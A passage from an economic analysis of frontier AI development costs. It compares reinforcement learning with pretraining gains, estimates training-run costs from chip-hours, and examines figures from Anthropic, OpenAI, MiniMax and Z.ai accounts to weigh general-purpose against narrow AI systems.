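| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies test on different text and in different units, so only comparisons within one company are meaningful. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. They predict text about as well as GPT-4o but score 15 to 22 points higher. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is more than four doublings of task length. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead spent much more on pretraining. The model's loss was 3% lower than GPT-4o's and it scored 10 points higher, less than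 half of o3's gain.

At that point, reinforcement learning gave more improvement for the money than pretraining, and OpenAI's next decision is consistent with this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier model in the series had used far more than the one before. The article gives a shortage of chips as another reason for the decrease. Continuing the trend would have occupied about half of OpenAI's processors for three months, while the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

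The index comparison makes reinforcement learning look better than it should in one respect. A reasoning model gets part of its advantage by using more compute for each answer, so some of the ability that appears to require little G also requires a higher g.

Ord argues that gains from reinforcement learning won't stay this cheap. From the charts that OpenAI released with o1, he estimated that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised scores only about as much as a tenfold increase in the compute spent on each answer. The early gains were affordable because developers had been spending so little on reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs 0.1. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 to 2, and another tenfold increase raises it from 2 to 11. The gain in ability may be the same both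 times, but the second step costs ten times as much. In early 2026 Ord thought that developers had about one tenfold increase left before reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining, and perhaps one more beyond that. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 on.

The record so far partly fits Ord's account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, as expected from a cheap new method. It also found that their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models, and that rise had not slowed by the end of 2026. But developers were no longer relying on reinforcement learning alone. Anthropic's pretraining loss, which stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, had fallen to 0.237 in Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released by December 2026. That model's index score was 179.4,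 compared with 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because pretraining and reinforcement learning improved together, the trend can't show whether reinforcement learning alone would have reached the limit Ord describes.

Researchers also disagree about how far reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. Kaplan treats the two as substitutes, warning that if developers agreed to limit pretraining, they would train smaller, cheaper pretrained models much harder with reinforcement learning. Pachocki describes the later stages of training as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. If he is right, reinforcement learning is cheap only because someone has already paid for the pretraining, and a developer who spent less on pretraining would soon have fewer abilities to draw out.

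The more important difference for the cost of versatility is how widely each method's gains spread across tasks. Pretraining improves prediction across everything in the training text at once. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Somebody also has to build each exercise, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments. Ord makes the related point that benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to ability on tasks that developers don't train for. To the extent that ability now comes from reinforcement learning, a general system looks more like a large collection of narrow abilities, each paid for separately, on a shared foundation. In the break-even condition this would mean a higher a, and fewer tasks that G covers at no extra cost.

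### Algorithmic progress

The curves above hold the training method fixed, but better methods reach the same loss with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient in this sense between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a little over two years of better methods would offset the eightfold increase in compute needed for a 10% lower loss. Some researchers think the estimate is ten times too high, but even then efficiency would have doubled every year.

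*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about six each year. The index also captures improvements made after pretraining, so one would expect a faster rate than for loss alone.

Neither rate has made frontier models cheap, because developers spend the savings on further ability. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1 times a year. Combined with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, this is equivalent to using ten times as much compute each year with the old methods. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in ability, so much so that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed under a compute threshold that several laws use to identify frontier models. But he adds that compute is still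 perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because finding better methods takes many experiments. Some of the cost has moved from the final training run to the research before it.

To find where the 22,000-fold gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues also removed the past decade's innovations one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 that multiplying their separate gains would give.

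The large gains depended on scale. The most important came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gave 77 times. The switch to the Chinchilla recipe also helped mainly large models. These two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The researchers estimate that the total gain for training with little compute was less than a hundredfold.

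Over a decade, better methods cut the cost of training large models far more than the cost of training small ones from scratch, which has made general systems more competitive with narrow ones. Developers of narrow systems can avoid this disadvantage by adapting a large model that someone else has trained. The evidence is also weaker than the precise figures suggest, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the results for larger models are extrapolated.

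AI is now also lowering the cost of finding better methods. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems doing AI research, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

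### The missing price of versatility

All these experiments vary the amount of training and hold its breadth roughly constant. Kaplan and colleagues trained every model on the same broad mixture of web pages, so developers can use their line to estimate how much compute a better general model needs, but not how much of that compute is due to its being general. To find out, researchers would have to train a second series on text from a single field and compare the compute each series needs to reach the same standard in that field.

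Average loss also barely reflects rare skills. Suppose a model learns something that matters for one token in 100,000, such as the notation of an obscure branch of chemistry, and its loss on those tokens drops by a full point. Its average loss falls by only 0.00001, too little to see in any of the published figures. This matters because the ability to do many rarely needed tasks is what makes a general system worth its fixed cost.

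The index has the opposite weakness of covering only tasks for which someone has written a test. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without improving it generally, and that benchmarks rarely aim to capture real-world complexity. Two models with the same score may also differ considerably in breadth, if one is excellent in a few fields and the other passable in many.

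These experiments are also limited because they measure only the compute used in the final training run, leaving out staff, data and failed runs. Two developers who reach the same loss with the same number of FLOP may therefore have spent very different amounts of money.

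## Training costs estimated from hardware

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, but they sometimes disclose how much compute it took, or which chips they used and for how long. Outsiders can estimate the cost from either disclosure.

### From FLOP to dollars

The calculation goes through chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

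cost = chip-hours × price of a chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the maximum number of FLOP a chip can perform per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

The Nvidia H100, which many developers have used for training since 2023, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation it does 2.97 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need 93.6 million chip-hours, which 50,000 chips would supply in 78 days. At $2 a chip-hour, the run would cost about $190 million.

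The answer depends heavily on two numbers that outsiders usually have to guess.

| Utilisation | $1 a chip-hour | $2 a chip-hour | $3 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $140 million | $281 million | $421 million |
| 30% | $94 million | $187 million | $281 million |
| 40% | $70 million | $140 million | $211 million |
| 50% | $56 million | $112 million | $169 million |

None of these values is far-fetched, yet the highest cost is 7.5 times the lowest.

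The FLOP count may also be an estimate. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Google researchers later put the run at 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million chip-hours. The V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so utilisation was about 20% of peak.

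The chip-hours required also depend on numerical precision, because chips can do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. The speed doubles on an H100, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic would take half the chip-hours of the example above. A FLOP figure alone doesn't show which precision a developer used.

The example can be checked against Grok 4, a general-purpose model from xAI. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or $1.99 a chip-hour. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known training run. These figures imply a utilisation of 57% and a cost of $98 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, about half the cost in the example. At 30% utilisation, the same run would have cost about $940 million. Epoch AI based its estimates on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had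 scaled up, not on xAI's accounts.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5% of the total.

### Renting, owning and buying the chips

The price of a chip-hour depends on whether the developer rents the chips or owns them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates training costs both ways. It covers 41 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each of the 41 was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it was released, between October 2015 and the end of 2023.

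The cloud-price method multiplies chip-hours by what a cloud company charged for that type of chip at the time. It is simple, but it tends to overstate the cost for large developers, which own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The amortised method counts only the value that the chips lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues took the purchase price of each chip together with its share of the servers and network, and assumed that it loses value as fast as newer chips improve. A chip is then worth about 72% of its price after one year. The cost of a run is approximately

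value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss at the start of the run. If a chip with its server and network equipment cost $40,000, using it when new would cost about $1.47 an hour. A year later, the same chip would cost $1.07 an hour. The cost of electricity comes on top.

Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as those from the amortised method, but the two methods gave similar growth rates. From 2016, the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and the cloud cost grew by a factor of 2.5. The most expensive training runs by the amortised method were GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. The estimates for Google's models are less certain than most because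 Google has never sold its own AI chips (TPUs), so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Excluding models trained on TPUs, growth was about threefold a year.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million amortised cost of the training run. The amortised figure is the right one for G in the break-even condition, because the chips go on to do other work. The $800 million is closer to what a newcomer would have to raise if it could not rent the chips.

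### Staff

For four models, Cottier and colleagues estimated total development cost, including compute for experiments and failed runs as well as the final training run. For staff costs, they counted the contributors each developer listed, assumed for most models that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project, and used median pay of $330,000 a year, including company shares.

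| Model | Developer | Staff share of development cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 29% to 49% |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 29% to 49% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 29% to 49% |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind | 49%, the highest of the four |

Staff account for roughly a fifth to a third of the cost, excluding equity. Nearly all the rest is hardware, with energy at 2% to 6%.

The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million and OpenAI's list of contributors grew from 25 to 284. Gemini Ultra's 49% staff share is probably unusual, partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply and partly because the model's paper named 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little. Cottier and colleagues warn against applying these shares to later models. They also left out the cost of acquiring data and of the data-centre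 buildings, so even their fullest estimate is too low.

### The trend since GPT-4

At 2.4 times a year, training costs would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In figures updated in November, Epoch AI (2026) gives a faster rate of 3.5 times a year. It reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.5 gives 3.3, close to the reported growth in cost.

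The difference between 2.4 and 3.5 may come partly from what each series includes. The older one starts in 2016 and covers any kind of system that used enough compute. Several of its early entries are programs that play Go, and their high costs would make the later rise look slower.

The record cost of a single training run has grown more slowly than either rate. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that by July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, which means the record has about doubled each year since March 2023. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought it to 18 times GPT-4's cost, or $740 million, and growth of 3.5 times a year to 65 times, or $2.6 billion.

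One possible reason is that the largest runs are missing from the data. Developers now keep their compute secret for competitive reasons, and Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some of the models in its database. The other possible reason is that developers no longer need a record-breaking run to build a leading model. Anthropic provided evidence for this in December 2026.

### Anthropic's disclosure

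Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Jared Kaplan's post on pretraining loss. Some of those models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) pointed out that Kaplan's figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

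A run just under the limit would cost $190 million under the worked example's assumptions, or $98 million at the rate implied by Grok 4. Many of the models used considerably less compute.

The thread also shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of frontier models, had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first of its Claude Opus 4 models. He had relied partly on Anthropic's profit margin from running the model, which helps indicate the model's size only if one also knows how efficiently the chips run. After Kaplan's post, he lowered his guess for those chips' efficiency, assumed a smaller model and a different number format, and cut his estimate of the training hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. All of these quantities were uncertain enough that he could change several at once and still match the known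 prices.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, and Nesov notes that the strongest ones, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that the next large pretraining run, which Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the two rates above, that run would cost between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion, although newer chips should lower the cost. If he is right, training costs will reach a billion dollars almost exactly when Cottier and colleagues projected.

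The disclosure does not change the trend in the largest training runs, but that trend no longer shows how much a frontier model has to cost. In 2026 Anthropic released record-setting models trained with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute, mainly because training methods had improved. Any cost trend that includes outsiders' guesses for Claude models is probably too steep in recent years.

The same may not hold for other developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. He also said that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that laws on large AI developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the level it had supported in California. A 10²⁵ FLOP run costs $10 million to $19 million at the rates above.

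Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A final training run costing $190 million would be less than 2% of that.

### Narrow systems by the same method

Developers of narrow systems have often been more open about their hardware than developers of general ones. The table applies a flat rate of $2 per chip-hour to reported chips and training times. These figures come from the developers, except those for T5 and GPT-3, which come from Google researchers. Each pair of rows lists a narrow or specialist system, then a more general one from around the same time.

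| System | What it does | Hardware and time | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero for Go (2018) | Plays one board game | 5,000 TPU v1, 13 days | 1.56 million | $3.1 million |
| BERT-Large (2018) | Many language tasks, after fine-tuning | 64 TPU v2, 4 days | 6,144 | $12,000 |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts protein structures | 64 TPU v3, 11 days | 16,896 | $34,000 |
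| T5 (2019) | Translation, summaries and other language tasks | 512 TPU v3, 20 days | 245,760 | $490,000 |
| ESM-2 (2022) | Models protein sequences | 512 V100, 60 days | 737,280 | $1.5 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Open-ended text | 10,000 V100, 14.8 days | 3.55 million | $7.1 million |
| GraphCast (2022) | Forecasts the weather | 32 TPU v4, 28 days | 21,504 | $43,000 |
| PaLM (2022) | Open-ended text and code | Up to 6,144 TPU v4, 64 days | 8.4 million | $17 million |

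The flat hourly price is crude, because a 2015 chip does much less calculation in an hour than a 2021 chip. But in the last three pairs, both systems used the same type of chip, so the ratio of their costs is the same at any hourly price. T5 took about 15 times as many chip-hours as AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 took about 5 times as many as ESM-2, and PaLM took 390 times as many as GraphCast.

In the first pair, the narrow system cost more. DeepMind's AlphaZero cost about 250 times as much to train for Go as BERT, a Google language model that others adapted to dozens of tasks. Google never rented out its first TPUs, so the $2 price is a guess, and the amortised method gives a much lower figure for AlphaZero. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each chip cost about $5,500. Adding its share of server and network brings that to $11,000, or $55 million for all 5,000 chips. If the chips were two and a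 half years old, a 13-day run would use up about $280,000 of their value. The same method gives about $1,700 for BERT, so AlphaZero still cost more than 160 times as much.

Go programs were among the most expensive AI systems of their day. Epoch AI's chart of models that ranked in the top ten for compute includes AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which all predate GPT-3.

The training costs of these systems depended on how they learned. AlphaZero started with only the rules and produced its own training data by playing millions of games against itself, running its network hundreds of times to choose each move. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and chess took only 9 hours on the same hardware, or about $90,000 at the flat price. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast learned from existing records. Laboratories had spent decades and billions of dollars working out the protein structures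 used to train AlphaFold 2, and weather agencies had assembled the archive used for GraphCast. The table excludes that spending. A narrow system is cheap to train when a modest amount of good data for its task already exists, but it can be very expensive when the system has to generate that data itself.

Chip-hours also understate the cost of small systems far more than of large ones, because they leave out staff. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors. For most of their models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that each person spent a fifth of their time on the project, at a full-time cost of $330,000 a year. On those assumptions, one year of the AlphaFold 2 team's work would cost $2.2 million, about 66 times the cost of the final training run. The project took longer than a year, so the true figure is probably higher.

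Including staff costs greatly changes the comparison with general models. By compute alone, PaLM cost 500 times as much as AlphaFold 2. If staff made up half of PaLM's total cost, slightly more than Cottier and colleagues found for Gemini Ultra, PaLM would have cost about $34 million, or 15 times as much as AlphaFold 2 with a year of staff time. Under the break-even condition, PaLM would then need to replace roughly 15 systems like AlphaFold 2 to recover its development cost, not counting the cost of adapting and running it.

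## What company accounts show

A company has to record everything it spends, so its accounts include the cost of the staff, experiments and failed training runs that chip-based estimates leave out.

### Why accounts differ from estimates of one training run

Company accounts cover a period, such as half a year, while an estimate of a training run covers one model. The accounts include salaries, marketing, models the company never released and the chips used to answer customers' requests. Because companies pay for a model before they release it, one year's accounts may contain much of the cost of the next year's models.

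Outsiders also assume a price per chip-hour, whereas a company records what it paid for compute, including for chips that stood idle. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. An estimate at a flat $2 a chip-hour would miss that extra cost.

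Some of the largest sums in the accounts are not costs of building AI. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* attributes $94.3 billion of it to notes that investors can exchange for shares, and to similar instruments. These became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was $1.26 billion.

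### Anthropic's share prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, which a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives figures from the filing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
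| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The $5.93 billion is the compute bill minus the two rows above it. About two thirds of compute spending in the first half of 2026 therefore went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and at most 27% to paying customers. The Financial Times gives a similar figure, about 25%, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*.

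Anthropic's spending on research and internal use grew fivefold in a year, while its cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. The break-even condition treats the development cost G as a single payment, but Anthropic pays it again every half-year, and the amount keeps rising. It has little choice if it wants to keep its customers. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop spending.

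The division between research and serving is less clear than it looks in the table. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it allocates them. Customers also wanted more compute than it could supply, so with more chips it would probably have spent more on serving them. And "internal use" includes work that engineers used to do by hand, so some spending that would once have appeared in the accounts as salaries now appears as compute. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

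Before the prospectus, outsiders had to rely on leaks. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion together. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for all compute, so the estimate was 7% too low. Epoch AI's estimate of total expenses, $9.7 billion, was 23% below the prospectus figure of $12.65 billion. Epoch AI had worked from a reported loss that excluded depreciation, which may explain part of the difference.

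Customers have paid for much of Anthropic's development cost. By the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used up about $9.4 billion, according to an analysis that thezvi quotes. Its compute bills since the start of 2023 came to roughly twice that. Some of the cash it held reflects the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*.

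### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times independently verified them. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 figures, from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), with Anthropic's for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's figure for sales and partner fees comes from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and its figure for research and administration is the rest of its operating expenses.

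| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Serving customers | $7.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Sales, marketing and partner fees | $5.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Research, development and administration | $20.8 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | $0.7 billion |

OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.8 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure was more than its revenue and two and a half times what it spent on serving customers. Of the $19.2 billion, $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely for training models. The other $8.6 billion must have covered staff, data and any other suppliers of compute.

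Serving customers cost OpenAI 57 cents per dollar of revenue and Anthropic 15 cents. The two companies have different kinds of customers. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week but only about 50 million subscribe. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic's figures are also more recent, and a year earlier it spent 88 cents per dollar of revenue. The cost per use of a general-purpose model may therefore be similar at both companies despite the difference in their accounts.

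### How much research compute goes into the final run

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of general-purpose models, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The proportions of total expenses below are calculated from amounts that Epoch AI extracted from their prospectuses.

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
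| Total expenses | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 15% | 23% |
| Other | 27% | 15% |

If staff and research compute are the main costs of development, staff account for 25% of development costs at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. Both shares are just below the 29% to 49% that Cottier and colleagues estimated for earlier American models.

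Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same prospectuses to estimate how much research compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. Because companies pay for a model some months before releasing it, Denain and Wu compared this spending with the models released in a period one quarter later, which for MiniMax was 2025. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the chip-hour formula, and took the figures for OpenAI from an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

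| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Research compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |

Most of the research compute went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

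OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron published three months later, are consistent with the estimate. They show $7.8 billion of research and development spending in 2024, which would cover $5 billion of compute and leave the rest for staff and data. On these figures, final training runs made up about 4% of OpenAI's total spending that year.

Anthropic probably fits the same pattern. If it paid for five final runs in the first half of 2026, each just under 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have cost $0.5 billion to $0.95 billion at the $98 million to $190 million per run derived earlier. That is 8% to 16% of the $5.93 billion. The number of runs is made up, and the strongest Claude models may have needed more compute.

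The shares for the two Chinese companies are rough estimates. Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. A run at the expensive end of both ranges costs 4.7 times as much as the same run at the cheap end. They simulated 50,000 combinations to measure the effect. They give utilisation for reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make the final runs more expensive. Z.ai's total also leaves out research done on its own hardware, though it seems to have rented most of the hardware it used.

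MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Training it cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is probably too low, because the spending used to calculate it still includes research on Hailuo.

All these shares are of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because experiments keep chips less busy than a long training run does. Chips sit idle between jobs, and jobs fail. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that took 10% of the money would account for 18% of the FLOP.

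### What followers can avoid paying

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should need to spend much less. Denain and Wu say that ideas spread through papers and rumours, that a developer can train on a stronger model's outputs or study its behaviour, and that knowing something is possible saves effort. A follower could then spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs.

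MiniMax has a higher share than OpenAI, though its lead largely disappears without Hailuo. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that data from three companies, with such wide error margins, can neither confirm nor refute the idea.

Even with more companies, the share would be a poor measure of the saving, because a follower that saves on old experiments may spend the money on new ones, which lowers the share again. Total spending is more informative. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, but the three companies' models were not equally good, so following can explain only part of the difference.

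The effect of search costs on the comparison between general and narrow systems depends on which developers have to search. Suppose the $500 million and $5 million in the earlier break-even example had paid only for final runs, and development as a whole cost ten times as much. If that is true of both kinds of system, the general one becomes cheaper at 102 tasks instead of 124. If developers of narrow systems can use published methods and skip the search, the general system becomes cheaper only at 1,235 tasks. The accounts can't show which case is closer to reality, because they come only from companies that build general-purpose models.

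### Growth in compute spending

Anthropic's compute bill for the whole of 2023 was $433 million, less than a twentieth of what it paid in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of that bill at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Total compute bills have been growing much faster than the record cost of a single training run, which has only about doubled each year since 2023.

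For a time, Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute costs. Those costs fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. They rose to 58% in the third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term capacity. Part of the recent growth in spending therefore came from higher prices, not more computing.

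### Purchase commitments

Developers order chips and data-centre space years in advance. In autumn 2026, press reports gave very different totals for what Anthropic had agreed to pay, because the company kept signing new contracts and reporters counted different kinds of agreement. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, for example, added chip leases to cloud contracts, while other reports gave only one of the two.

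| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Minimum purchases agreed by the end of June, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| $321 billion | Leases signed by the end of June that had not yet begun, mostly for compute | Hindustan Times |
| $518 billion | Cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in a September draft | The Korea Times |
| Over $600 billion | About $450 billion of cloud agreements and $160 billion of chip leases, in an October draft | Asianet Newsable |
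| $782 billion to $807 billion | All the deals named in the October prospectus, mixing minimums, upper limits and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the amended prospectus of 2 November | CNN Chile |

The first two rows do not overlap and add up to $587 billion. Tom's Hardware counts another $245 billion in minimum payments and leases signed after June, which brings the sum to $832 billion, fairly close to the final total.

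These totals each cover several years. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* explains that the $518 billion covers a decade and that Anthropic can cancel about a fifth of it, though the Korea Times described it as spending for the coming year. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The last payments are due in 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The payments up to 2030 average about $105 billion a year, compared with the current rate of nearly $40 billion.

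Some contracts are also much easier to leave than others. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon at least $224.5 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its original agreement with SpaceX, as Willison (2026) quoted it in May, was for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, Anthropic can leave by paying for roughly three more months, or about $9 billion.

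The commitments are a poor guide to what the next general-purpose model will cost, because Anthropic will use the same chips for customers and for research. The cost of running a model normally rises with each request, but a company that has already agreed to pay for the chips pays almost nothing extra per request until they are fully used, and it still has to pay for them if demand falls short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold a year when it had planned for tenfold, according to Hindustan Times.

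### Why accounts do not put a price on versatility

The published accounts don't divide research spending by model, let alone by ability. OpenAI's $19.2 billion is an upper limit on what it spent in 2025 to make its models broader or easier to talk to, but the true amount could be a small part of that. Some of the money went toward making models better at tasks they could already do, which a developer of a narrow system would also have to pay for.

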